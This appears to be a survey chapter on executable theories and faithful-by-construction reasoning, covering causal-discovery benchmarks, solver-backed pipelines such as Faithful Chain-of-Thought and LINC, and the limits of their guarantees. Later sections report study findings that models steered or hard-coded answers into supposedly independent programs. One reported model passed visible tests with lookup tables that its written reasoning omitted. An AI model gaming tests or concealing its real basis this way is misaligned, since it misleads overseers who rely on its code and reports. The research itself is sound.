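*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial laboratory to test whether a program that keeps predicting well has found the real mechanism. A hidden causal model, consisting of a causal diagram and an equation for each property, determines the properties of some crystals, such as temperature and resonance frequency. An AI agent studies records of earlier measurements and can experiment on one crystal. It then has to predict the resonance frequency of a second crystal, whose other properties it can see, and submit the causal diagram and the equation for frequency.

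With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal diagrams had an average F1 score of only 0.471. F1 combines the share of submitted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the agent found. For example, an agent would get this score by submitting nine arrows, four of which were among the eight true ones.

The agent can see all the other properties of the second crystal, so it only needs the equation for frequency. It can be completely wrong about how temperature affects conductivity and still get the answer right. That mistake would matter if someone changed the temperature and wanted to know what else would happen. When GPT-5.2 saw some records and also ran its own experiments, its accuracy fell to 80%, but its F1 score rose to 0.80. Someone who judged the agents only by their predictions would have chosen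 the version with the worse causal model.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. When Yang and colleagues replaced linear equations with quadratic ones, the accuracy of the smaller model, GPT-5-mini, fell from 48% to 24%. It still found many of the right causal links but got their equations wrong.

CausaLab doesn't test executable theories in the strict sense, because the agent submits its prediction and its hypothesis separately. Failed runs often ended with a hypothesis that contradicted data the agent had already collected, with about half of the experiment budget unused. Adding a step where the agent checked its hypothesis against the data raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%. A search that scores hypotheses by running them does this check automatically.

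### When the theory is wrong and when the test is

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent's theory by running it. The benchmark has 22 simulated worlds of moving particles with unfamiliar physics, such as invisible particles or forces that change over time. The agent chooses where to place test particles and watches how they move. At the end it submits a Python function for the law and an explanation in English. The benchmark uses the function to predict new trajectories, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation using a rubric written by people. To pass, an agent needs accurate trajectories and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

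The strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of worlds on a single attempt and half of all worlds at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, at 0.002 compared with 0.01 for Opus 4.7, but passed fewer worlds. The two models' average explanation scores, 0.59 and 0.61, are too close to show a real difference in understanding. There is better evidence that predictions can improve without explanations improving: when GPT-5.5 got more rounds of experiments, its predictions kept getting better, but its explanations didn't improve significantly after the fourth round. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust its parameters.

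A low explanation score doesn't always mean that the theory is wrong. In *LLM-IDEA*, Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) checked whether an agent could discover what the rubric requires in the benchmark's 11 public worlds. In two of them, the rubric gives top marks for attributing the force to a "fractional operator" instead of an ordinary power law. But the two are mathematically identical in this simulator, so no experiment open to the agent could favour one over the other. For example, when the operator's setting is 0.5, the force is exactly an inverse-square law.

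Shetty and Braga-Neto then looked at every case in which a model's average prediction error in a world was low. In the two worlds with the impossible distinction, all 15 such cases fell short of the required explanation score. In worlds where the benchmark's default experiment could settle everything the rubric covered, 5 of 9 such cases did. The sample is small, but those five cases are more informative because the agents could have found the right explanation but predicted well without it.

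The same ambiguity can affect the constants in an equation. One standard test problem describes an electrical circuit by

dx/dt = (c₀ − x/c₁) / c₂

Doubling c₀ and c₂ while halving c₁ leaves the equation unchanged, so measurements of *x* can never determine all three constants. Shetty and Braga-Neto built a tool that detects such cases, so an agent can stop searching or look for a different kind of measurement. Of 62 standard test systems, 60 had no such problem even with the first batch of data. So when a search gets stuck, it will more often be because it needs better candidates or better experiments than because no answer is possible.

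### Running the mechanism in new situations

A direct way to test a causal theory is to run it in situations that were not used to find it. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) does this with small systems of on/off variables. The benchmark gives an AI model several "worlds", some with interventions that force certain variables on or off. The model then writes a logical formula for each variable that depends on others. The benchmark runs these formulas in the training worlds and in new worlds with different interventions. It compares only the results, so a formula that looks different from the original still counts as correct if it gives the same results.

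A program that fits every training world may still be the wrong one. Suppose variables A and B have the same value in every training world, and Y is on exactly when they are. Then `Y = A`, `Y = B` and `Y = A and B` all fit perfectly. If someone forces A on and B off, the first formula predicts that Y will be on, and the other two predict that it will be off.

The table shows the results on 250 problems in which the models weren't given the order in which the variables affect one another. The last two rows are for conventional search programs without a language model.

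| Method | Fits all training worlds | Fits all training and new worlds | Share of fitting programs that also work in all new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 29.2% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 16.4% | 39.4% |
| Exact symbolic search | 90.0% | 53.6% | 59.6% |
| Causal-structure search with formula fitting | 99.6% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

More than half of GPT-5.4's formulas that fitted every training world failed in at least one new world. About four in ten of the perfectly fitting programs from conventional searches also failed. In these cases, the training data allowed more than one theory, and the search returned the wrong one. Newer language models may well be better at finding formulas that fit, but that wouldn't be enough to ensure they find the right one.

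Batzoglou confirmed this on 100 of the problems by adding training worlds that ruled out every alternative the searches had found. After that, every language-model program that fitted the training worlds also worked in all the new ones, though the models still often failed to find a fitting program. Researchers studying nature can't copy this method directly, because Batzoglou used the true mechanism to generate the extra worlds. They can only run experiments that distinguish between the theories they have thought of.

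The formulas that failed in new worlds were faithful throughout, because their stated rules produced both the correct outputs in the training worlds and the incorrect outputs in the new ones. A faithful program can therefore be the wrong theory, even if it fits all the data collected so far.

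## Translating a question into code and letting a solver answer it

The searches described so far score a program by how well it fits data. A question asked in English usually comes with no data to fit, so a solver's answer is only as reliable as the generator's translation of the question into code.

### One question from English to answer

Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Lyu and colleagues built in 2023, shows the basic design. Suppose Claire eats a three-egg omelette every morning, and someone asks how many dozens of eggs she will eat in four weeks. The generator is Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write code, and its prompt contains eight worked examples followed by the new question. It splits the question into smaller ones and writes a line of Python for each:

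```
eggs_in_dozen = 12      # general knowledge
eggs_in_omelet = 3      # stated in the question
omelets_per_week = 7    # general knowledge: 7 days in a week
eggs_per_week = eggs_in_omelet * omelets_per_week
eggs_4_weeks = eggs_per_week * 4
dozens_4_weeks = eggs_4_weeks / eggs_in_dozen
answer = dozens_4_weeks
```

The original comments are longer. Each one gives the sub-question, the earlier sub-questions it depends on, and the words or background knowledge that support it. A Python interpreter then ignores the comments and computes 21 eggs a week and 84 eggs in four weeks, or 7 dozen.

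When the same model reasoned in ordinary sentences, it reached 84 eggs and gave that as its answer without converting to dozens. A calculator wouldn't have helped, because the arithmetic was right. The coded version started with the question of how many eggs are in a dozen, which made the conversion hard to forget. So some of the benefit can come from how the generator breaks up the question, not from the solver.

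The guarantee of faithfulness covers the code but not the comments. Lyu and colleagues didn't enforce any match between the two in their main experiments, so a comment could describe one calculation while the code performs another. Someone who reads only the comments is therefore still trusting the model's self-explanation.

### Results on ten datasets

The same design works for other kinds of question if the programming language and the solver change. The table shows the four domains that Lyu and colleagues tested, with gains in percentage points over ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. The figures come from the February 2023 version of the paper and are for one program per question.

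| Domain | Datasets | Example | Solver | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 5 | How many dozens of eggs? | Python interpreter | 4.4 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 3 | Would a pear sink in water? | Python or Datalog interpreter | 4.0 |
| Household planning | 1 | Throw away a spilled coke and bring something to clean with | Planner | 1.9 |
| Family relations | 1 | How is Vincent related to Gabrielle? | Rules such as "a daughter's son is a grandson" | 18.1 |

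Datalog is a language for stating facts and rules. In the planning example, the generator writes only the goal, which is that the coke is in the bin and the user has a sponge. The planner then finds a sequence of eight actions that achieves it.

Faithful Chain-of-Thought beat ordinary chain-of-thought on nine of the ten datasets. It scored 72.1% against 63.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 80.8% against 59.9% on questions about dates.

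Lyu and colleagues' method did worse than both baselines on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. It scored 63.0%, compared with 73.2% for chain-of-thought and 67.1% for the same model answering without reasoning. On the questions that only chain-of-thought got right, 29% of the method's failures involved syntax errors. Lyu and colleagues suspected that Codex had seen too little Datalog in training.

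They also noted that the hard part of these questions is finding the right facts, which a solver can't help with. For the pear question, the generator writes that a pear has a density of 0.6 and water a density of 1, and the solver only compares the two numbers. If the generator had written 1.6 for the pear, the solver would have returned the answer that pears sink.

OpenAI has since retired Codex, the model behind these scores, and the results depend heavily on which model writes the code. When Arakelyan and colleagues, whose own system is described below, reran the pipeline with GPT-3.5 in 2024, the score on GSM8K rose slightly to 75.8%. But it fell from 99.1% to 52.3% on a set of questions about sport, and from 58.9% to 12.1% on the family relations questions.

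### What the solver contributes

Lyu and colleagues measured how much the solver contributed by removing it and having Codex write the code and then predict the answer itself. Accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K, 22.9 on dates and 19.4 on family relations. On planning it rose by 2.9 points, perhaps because each action in the plan corresponds closely to a part of the goal, leaving little to work out.

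The 50.8-point drop from removing the solver overstates the solver's value. Without it, the system scores about 21% on GSM8K, barely above the 19.7% that Codex gets by answering immediately and far below the 63.1% it gets by reasoning in sentences. This is probably because writing "3 × 7 = 21 eggs" does part of the arithmetic along the way, while writing `eggs_per_week = eggs_in_omelet * omelets_per_week` leaves all of it for the end. The 9 points by which the whole pipeline beat chain-of-thought on GSM8K are a fairer estimate of what it adds there.

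*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) ran a similar test with logic problems. A language model translates the premises and conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language with phrases like "for all x". Prover9, an automated theorem prover, then returns true, false or uncertain. In one comparison, the language model wrote the formulas but judged the conclusion without the prover. On FOLIO, a set of problems written by experts, the smallest model did no better this way than if it had always answered "uncertain". With Prover9 it scored 56.0%, compared with 41.8% using chain-of-thought.

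The prover helped most with long deductions. On ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated problems, GPT-3.5's chain-of-thought answers were no better than chance once a proof needed more than one step. With the prover, its accuracy stayed almost perfect up to five steps, the length of the longest proofs in the dataset. The model translates each sentence only once, however many steps the proof takes.

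### How much of the reasoning each system hands over

In PAL (Gao et al.) and Program of Thoughts (Chen et al.), both from November 2022, a language model writes Python and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter does the arithmetic, but the model's code determines which steps it takes and in what order.

As *Logic-LM* points out, this suits calculations better than logic puzzles, which often involve trying out a possibility, splitting into cases or eliminating options. Its own generator therefore describes the problem and leaves the method to the solver. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, it might write:

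```
blue_book in {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
yellow_book in {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
blue_book > yellow_book
```

These lines place the blue book somewhere to the right of the yellow one. They leave ten possible pairs of positions, which the solver narrows down as the generator adds more clues. The code does not specify where the solver should start.

SatLM (Ye et al., 2023) also states problems as constraints, and Logic-LM uses SatLM's format for law-school admission test questions. One such constraint is that Xena and exactly three other technicians repair radios. The generator writes the constraints and a query, and Z3, a solver developed at Microsoft, checks which assignments satisfy them.

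| System | What the generator writes | What the solver works out |
|---|---|---|
| PAL, Program of Thoughts | The steps of a calculation | The numbers |
| Faithful Chain-of-Thought | Steps, or a goal for planning | Numbers, comparisons or a plan |
| LINC | Premises and a conclusion in first-order logic | Whether the conclusion follows |
| SatLM | Constraints and a query | Which assignments satisfy the constraints |
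| Logic-LM | Rules, first-order logic or constraints, depending on the problem | A deduction or an assignment |

When the solver does more of the reasoning, the generator has fewer chances to make a mistake. A Python program for the bookshelf puzzle could describe every clue correctly and still miss a case, but a constraint solver searches all the cases. However, the code no longer shows how the answer was reached, so a reader who wants the steps has to look at the solver's proof or search.

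Logic-LM also has a component that turns the solver's output into an answer. For simple outputs this is a fixed rule, such as reporting a proved statement as "true". For others it can be a language model, which might read a list of vehicles numbered by age and write that the convertible is the oldest. In those cases the answer the user sees comes from a network, so only the solver's raw output is faithful by construction.

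### When the code doesn't run

Generated code often fails. Olausson and colleagues found syntax errors in 38% of the translations by StarCoder+, their smallest model, 24% of those by GPT-3.5 and 13% of those by GPT-4. The most common mistake was using one symbol in two incompatible ways. For example, Prover9 rejects code that combines `Summer(July4)`, which treats summer as a property of the fourth of July, with `Loves(Alex, Summer)`, which treats it as a thing that Alex loves.

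In the basic version of Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a program that crashes counts as a wrong answer. Lyu and colleagues also tried generating 40 programs per question and taking the most common result, so the system can still answer correctly when some programs crash. LINC similarly generates ten translations, discards those that Prover9 rejects, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

Voting keeps the answer faithful by construction, because the answer follows from the programs and a counting rule. But the explanation is now the whole set of programs. If six translations lead to "true" and three to "false", showing the user only one of the six hides the disagreement. The six may also encode different readings of the question.

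Logic-LM sends the solver's error message back to the language model, along with examples of common errors and their fixes, and asks for a corrected version. It repeats this until the code runs or it reaches a limit. The answer still comes from the final version of the code, so the guarantee still holds. But the model may get rid of the error without correcting the translation. In the summer example, renaming one of the two symbols would clear Prover9's error, but the code would no longer connect the fourth of July to what Alex loves.

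Sometimes no version of the code runs. The system can then decline to answer or fall back on the language model's own answer. Falling back will usually raise accuracy, since some of those answers will be right, but it loses the guarantee of faithfulness for that question because no program produced the answer. The user may still see the failed program next to the answer and mistake it for an explanation.

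Across the models that Arakelyan and colleagues tested, 67% of the generated logic programs ran on average. At that rate, a system that fell back on the model whenever its code failed would answer about a third of questions with no guarantee. Questions that are hard to express formally would be overrepresented in that third, because code is more likely to fail on them. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show any of this, so such a system needs to label each answer with how it was produced.

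### When the code runs but states a different problem

Valid code that describes a different problem from the one the user asked about is harder to notice than a crash. In one GSM8K question, Martin would lose 1.25 pounds a week eating cereal for breakfast or gain 1.75 pounds a week eating doughnuts, and the task is to find the difference between his two possible weights after five weeks. The generated code didn't give the loss and the gain opposite signs, so subtracting one from the other gives 2.5 pounds instead of the correct 15.

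Lyu and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers on GSM8K:

| Cause | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong sub-question | 49 |
| Right sub-question, wrong code | 24 |
| Misunderstood wording | 12 |
| Output cut off | 7 |
| Error in the dataset's own answer | 5 |
| Missing sub-question | 3 |

None of the errors was arithmetical. In 64 of the 100 cases, the generator misread the question or broke it up wrongly. The system got about 28% of all GSM8K questions wrong, so if these cases are typical, about 18% of all questions went wrong in this way. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the 100 cases partly for variety.

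Translations of logic problems often leave out necessary information. Olausson and colleagues give an example in which any person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. GPT-4 translated both statements but never wrote that Harry is a person, so Prover9 couldn't conclude that he gained knowledge. In another example, GPT-4 described a man called Heinrich Schmidt with the single symbol `NaziGermanPolitician`. Prover9 treats this symbol as an arbitrary label, so it returned "uncertain" when asked whether he was German.

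Both mistakes led to "uncertain" instead of a false statement. This fits the overall results on FOLIO, where LINC with GPT-4 missed more of the true and false conclusions than chain-of-thought did, but was more often right when it answered "true" or "false". Arithmetic code lacks this safeguard, because a Python program that leaves out a fact will usually still return a number.

Translation accuracy depends on the text. With GPT-4, LINC scored 98.3% on ProofWriter's short artificial sentences but only 72.5% on FOLIO. Chain-of-thought scored 75.3% on FOLIO, but the difference was only about five questions out of 182 and was not statistically significant. Prover9 follows sound rules of deduction, so nearly all of LINC's errors on FOLIO must have come from the formulas Prover9 received. More than 27.5% of the translations could be bad, since a bad translation can still lead to the right answer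 by luck.

Voting catches translation errors only if they vary. If GPT-4 tends to write `NaziGermanPolitician` every time, ten translations will contain the same mistake. Translating the formula back into English, similar to the round trip that Bengio proposed for scientific hypotheses, wouldn't reveal it either, because the result would be "Heinrich Schmidt was a Nazi German politician", which matches the premise exactly. Anyone who reads that sentence can infer that Schmidt was a politician, but the prover can't derive this from the single predicate.

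A better check is to query the solver for something that any reader of the original text would know. If it can't derive whether Schmidt was a politician, the translation has lost information. People can also read the sub-questions, and Lyu and colleagues argue that even users who can't program could correct a wrong one by editing or deleting it. Such corrections would address about half of the GSM8K errors they examined, if users noticed them. They did not test how people would use the comments to correct errors, leaving that for future work.

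### Simulating the solver instead of running it

Some questions do not translate into formal code. *FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?" A programmer would have to define what counts as a part and what counts as tasting good, and a solver cannot fill in whatever those definitions leave vague.

FLARE therefore has a language model simulate the solver. The model writes a plan, then a program in Prolog, a language in which a solver normally searches through facts and rules for a proof. It then writes out what such a search might look like, adding common sense where the code is incomplete, so the code doesn't have to run. Finally, it reads the question, plan, code and simulated search, and gives an answer.

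This gives up faithfulness by construction, so Arakelyan and colleagues measure faithfulness instead. They take the programs that work, run them in a real Prolog engine, and compare each real search with the simulated one, line by line. They also treat a fact in the simulated search as a hallucination if it is neither in the code nor derived by the search.

Models with more faithful simulations were also more accurate on average. But this is a comparison across models, so it may only mean that stronger models do better at both. Even a perfect match wouldn't guarantee a faithful answer, because the model still sees the original question when it writes its final answer.

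Arakelyan and colleagues found that running the code strictly gave the right answer in only 47% of cases on average, and they argue that this approach works poorly on questions that need common sense. With GPT-3.5, FLARE scored 65.5% on StrategyQA, while Faithful Chain-of-Thought scored 51.5%, about the same as guessing on yes-or-no questions. On the sport questions, FLARE scored 85.6% and Faithful Chain-of-Thought scored 52.3%.

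The StrategyQA result is the more convincing of the two, because Faithful Chain-of-Thought also lost there with Codex. Codex got 99.1% of the sport questions right by running code, so they can't be inherently unsuited to execution. Some of the other comparisons are weak evidence about solvers. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, Faithful Chain-of-Thought scored 0 on six of the nine datasets, including simple arithmetic that the model could do in ordinary sentences. All the models in the study wrote working Prolog at least half the time, so a score of 0 looks more like a failure to follow the required format than an inability to write code.

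It is also unclear whether code helps with common sense when no solver runs it. In a separate test on three models, Arakelyan and colleagues removed the Prolog program and simulated search, so each model answered straight after writing its plan. Average accuracy fell from 64% to 34% on GSM8K but stayed at 68% on StrategyQA, so the program and search did not improve the average there.

### Solvers and stronger models

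Better language models have less to gain from a solver. The comparison by Arakelyan and colleagues includes these scores for GPT-4:

| Dataset | Chain-of-thought | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (step-by-step deduction) | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 75.3% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT (law-school admission puzzles) | 35.1% | 43.0% |

The solver still helped with puzzles that require searching through many arrangements. On straightforward deductions, GPT-4 was almost perfect when it reasoned in ordinary language, so a formal translation mostly added chances for error.

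None of these comparisons includes reasoning models, which are trained to work through long chains of steps before answering. Arakelyan and colleagues left them out deliberately, and the other systems date from 2023 or earlier. The scores therefore don't show whether a solver would make a current model more accurate, though a developer might still want a solver for faithfulness.

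## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves open

Whether a system searches for a theory or translates a question into code, the last step is a solver running a program and returning the result. Faithfulness by construction is a strong guarantee, but it applies only to this step, not to the search or translation before it.

### The guarantee as a formula

Call the program *p*, its input *x* and the answer *y*. Let *g* stand for everything about the generator, including its training, its prompt and any reasoning it did before writing the program. If the solver reads only *p* and *x*, and nothing alters its output on the way to the user, then

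P(y | p, x, g) = P(y | p, x)

Someone who knows the program *p* and the input *x* can't predict the answer any better by also studying the generator. Together, *p* and *x* fix a single answer if the program is deterministic, like the falling-stone formula, or a distribution of answers if it is probabilistic. The generator can affect the answer only through the program it writes.

When a system holds a pool of weighted programs, *p* is the whole pool, including the weights. When the generator copies the numbers from a question into the code, as it did for Claire's omelettes, the program needs no separate input and determines the answer, 7 dozen eggs, by itself.

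The formula does not require *p* to be correct. As *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an interpreter runs a mistranslated program just as faithfully as a correct one. The formula also does not limit what the generator can write into *p*. A 1,000-bit program can contain up to 1,000 bits of whatever the generator worked out beforehand, possibly including the answer.

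### Why the generator wrote this program

A program shows how its answer was reached, but not why the generator wrote that program. Suppose a language model has to write a rule for deciding a loan application, and the applicant's postcode biases the model's internal computation towards refusal. The model then writes a program that refuses anyone who has held their job for less than three years, which includes this applicant. The refusal follows from the program, but a reviewer reading the code would find no sign that the postcode influenced it.

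*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes this problem in text classifiers like the one Jain and colleagues built, where one network selects a snippet and another classifies it. In the paper's imagined example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector predicts that the review is negative because of the word "Iran", which in this example appears mostly in negative reviews. It then passes only the word "disappointed" to the classifier, which labels the review negative. The snippet is a faithful explanation of what the classifier did, but nobody could tell from it that changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the result.

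A selector could also encode its decision in the position of the snippet, for instance by taking it from the start of positive reviews and the end of negative ones. To test for this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict a system's decisions using only the positions of the selected words. Lei and colleagues trained their system's selector and classifier together, while Jain and colleagues trained theirs separately.

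| Task | Random guessing | Lei and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| Sentiment in single sentences | 50% | 59.7% | 52.2% |
| Electronics reviews | 50% | 60.8% | 58.4% |
| News topics | 25% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| Results of medical trials | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |

Predictions from positions alone beat guessing in nearly every case. Training the networks separately usually weakened the signal but didn't remove it. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the classifiers used the signal. The signal may also come from the reviews themselves. If unhappy reviewers tend to save their verdict for the last line, a selector that picks words only for their meaning would pick later words from negative reviews.

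Their proposed remedy reverses the order. The classifier first decides from the full text, and the selector then looks for a snippet that leads the same classifier to the same decision. The choice of snippet can't influence the original decision, which has already been made. Jacovi and Goldberg call this design faithful by construction too, since it presents the snippet only as supporting evidence, but the snippet is no longer the basis of the decision. The equivalent for executable theories would be a network that answers first and then finds a program with the same output, which would give up the guarantee in the formula.

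Generators that write code also often reach an answer before they write the program. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks, and told them to leave the solving to the program. In 77% of 2,000 attempts, the models still produced a complete answer in their reasoning before writing the program.

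Most of the programs then computed the answer again from scratch. But 28 were "steered", meaning that they ran a real search arranged to arrive at the answer the model already had. For example, a program for planning visits to several friends might try the friends in exactly the order the model had settled on. Someone reading only the code would see an ordinary search. Amonkar and colleagues could spot the steering because they had the models' full reasoning. They left out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because the developers of those models provide at most a summary of the reasoning.

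### Answers written into the program

A program can also contain the answer as a constant. In a search that scores programs by fit and length, this gains nothing. Take the coin that landed heads three times. Program A, the fair coin, gives those flips a probability of 1/8. Program C has the flips written into it:

```
def program_C():
    listed = [1, 1, 1]
    for value, flip in zip(listed, [1, 1, 1]):
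        observe(bernoulli(value), flip)
    return 0.5
```

Since `bernoulli(1)` always lands heads, program C gives the data a probability of 1, which is eight times better than program A. But it also has to store the list. If that takes one bit per flip and the two programs are otherwise equally long, then:

- Program A ends with 2⁻ᴸ × 1/8.
- Program C ends with 2⁻⁽ᴸ⁺³⁾ × 1, which is also 2⁻ᴸ × 1/8.

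The same happens with any number of flips, because a list of *n* flips multiplies the fit by 2ⁿ and adds *n* bits to the program. Program C is in effect a second copy of the fair-coin theory. A program also can't gain influence by adding a made-up fourth flip to its list, because the extra bit halves its weight, and the list that ends in heads exactly balances the one that ends in tails.

Only the penalty for length keeps program C from beating program A. Without it, C would win by a factor of eight after three flips and more than a million after twenty.

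A pipeline that writes one program per question doesn't have this protection. It has to produce only one answer and has no data to fit, so the shortest program for Claire's eggs is `answer = 7`. A preference for short programs would make that program more likely to be chosen. The program is faithful, since the system returns 7 because the code sets the answer to 7, but it doesn't explain why 7 is the answer.

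Of the 2,000 programs in Amonkar and colleagues' study, 1,791 ran. Another language model sorted them by how much they took from the earlier reasoning. Its labels matched those of a person or a second model for 57 of 60 programs. The last column covers cases where the earlier reasoning reached a wrong answer.

| Kind of program | Number | Correct when the reasoning was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded: prints an answer from the reasoning | 47 | 0 of 19 |
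| Partly fixed: computes the answer, with some decisions filled in | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered: searches in an order that favours the earlier answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent: searches from scratch | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

Hard-coding was rare, and 40 of the 47 cases came from one model planning meetings in Python. But the hard-coded programs never recovered from a mistake in the reasoning, whereas independent programs recovered about a third of the time. When the reasoning was right, all 26 hard-coded programs that the researchers could check were correct, so nobody could tell them from real searches by accuracy alone.

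Even independent programs printed the same wrong answer as the reasoning in 37 of the 84 cases. A model that misreads a problem can put the same misreading into its reasoning and its code, and running the code then appears to confirm the mistake.

Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, found a similar pattern in programs for maths problems. About 16% of the programs that StarCoder2, an open model, wrote for school-level problems returned a result without any working. On a harder set, 46% of its programs without working were correct, compared with 10% of those that called a maths library and 17% of those that used basic arithmetic. The model may have skipped the working mainly on questions that were easy for it, so these figures don't show that skipping it improves accuracy. But a developer who selected programs by accuracy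 alone would have favoured those that contained no working to inspect.

The remedy is to make one program answer many inputs:

```
def dozens(eggs_per_omelette, weeks):
    return eggs_per_omelette * 7 * weeks / 12
```

A function that always returns 7 fails when the input is six weeks. A table of answers could still work, but it grows with every input it covers. If each answer takes 6 bits and the formula takes 200, the table is shorter than the formula for up to 33 inputs and longer after that.

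Amonkar and colleagues tried a version of this remedy. They replaced the names, times and places in a problem with placeholders and supplied the real values only when the program ran, so the models couldn't write the answer into their code. The models devoted 97% less text to solving the problem. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, which may be due to chance, though one model's accuracy at planning meetings in Python rose from 66% to 82%. Warning the models not to precompute answers worked less well. It almost eliminated hard-coded programs, but the models still did most of the solving in their reasoning and sometimes fixed part of the answer in the code.

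The researchers tested placeholders on only two of their four datasets, where the values can be cleanly separated from the structure of the problem. The method would not help determine whether a pear sinks in water, because the generator has to supply the values for that question.

The generator also mustn't see the inputs used for testing. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a small language model trained to write code with rewards for passing visible tests. Many of its programs were lookup tables that passed those tests and failed hidden ones. After ordinary training, the model's written reasoning often described debugging in general terms and left out the table. But anyone who opened the program could see the table, which is one reason to read the code instead of the model's account of it.

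### Names and comments

The guarantee doesn't cover names any more than it covers comments, because a solver treats names as arbitrary labels. Here is the falling-stone program with a misleading comment and variable name:

```
def fall_time(height):
    # Corrects for air resistance
    drag = 9.8
    return (2 * height / drag) ** 0.5
```

The code still returns 2.02 seconds for a drop of 20 metres, and it doesn't correct for anything. Deleting the comment and renaming `drag` to `v1` wouldn't change any prediction.

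A physicist would notice the mistake in a formula this short, but it would be much harder to spot in a program with fifty conditions on variables such as `trustworthy` or `severe`, where readers get most of the meaning from the names. One test is to change the named quantity and see whether the output changes as the name implies. Setting air resistance to zero should give the time for a fall in a vacuum, but setting `drag` to zero makes this program crash.

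Sometimes a program's comments contain all the reasoning. Al-Khalili and colleagues examined the GPT-4o-mini programs whose code showed no working and found that many solved the problem in comments and then returned the result. The interpreter ran only the line with the result, so these programs were ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning written as code.

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, show how far a description can drift from correct statements next to it. They trained small language models to describe code in prose and to fill in structured claims about it, such as how its running time grows with list length. They also trained the models' internal representation of the prose to predict the correct claims, which it did with 98.6% accuracy in the most detailed version of the experiment.

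Given a standard sorting program, a model correctly claimed that the running time grows with the square of the list's length, but its prose described the program as one that "computes the sum of a list with a single pass". In the examples the researchers reviewed, the prose gave the right growth rate about 18% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

That figure is weak evidence of how often models mislabel code in practice, because the training data deliberately paired each program with an explanation of a different one. The experiment is more informative about the proposed fix. Making the training signal for the internal representation up to 10,000 times stronger didn't improve the prose, because that signal never acted on the words the model produced. Similarly, checking the structured part of an explanation doesn't make the sentences around it reliable.

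### Neural networks inside the program

Some programs call neural networks as they run. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two systems that do this. ViperGPT answers questions about images by writing Python code that calls vision models. Chain of Code lets a language model handle steps that are hard to program. A program of this kind could check whether a car park has space:

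```
def has_space(photo):
    cars = count_cars(photo)    # a neural network
    return cars < 20
```

The formula for the guarantee still holds if *p* includes the network, but *p* then contains millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. The readable part explains only how the answer follows from the count. This is still useful, because a person can count the cars and correct the figure. At the other extreme, `return ask_model(question)` is a one-line program that leaves nothing to inspect. (Having a network imitate the solver, as Arakelyan and colleagues did, is different again, because then the program no longer fixes the answer.)

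A network's output may also carry more information than its name suggests. Researchers have studied this in *concept bottleneck models*, which predict in two stages. First, a network scores an input on concepts that people understand, such as whether an animal has fur. A second predictor then identifies the animal from those scores alone.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates *leakage* with the example of telling cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so these concepts shouldn't help. But the first network can score fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs. The second predictor then identifies the animal by comparing the two scores.

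Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the first network was trained without information about the final task. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The first network learned to score whether an image showed a 4 and whether it showed a 5. The right answer was always no, so the concepts contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network given only the scores should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%.

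This happens because the first network is more confident about some images than others. For example, a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the network's confidence in each "no" reveals something about the digit's shape.

In another experiment, a model had to predict whether at least two of three unrelated numbers were positive, using concepts for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Knowing the true signs of two numbers allows an AUC of at most 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two named concepts also carried information about the third number.

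Replacing scores with yes-or-no values reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Mahinpei and colleagues generated 100 random concepts with no meaning and again predicted whether digits were odd or even. Accuracy was 92% with scores and still 78% with yes-or-no values. A program that makes many yes-or-no calls to networks could therefore get far more information about its input than the names of those calls suggest.

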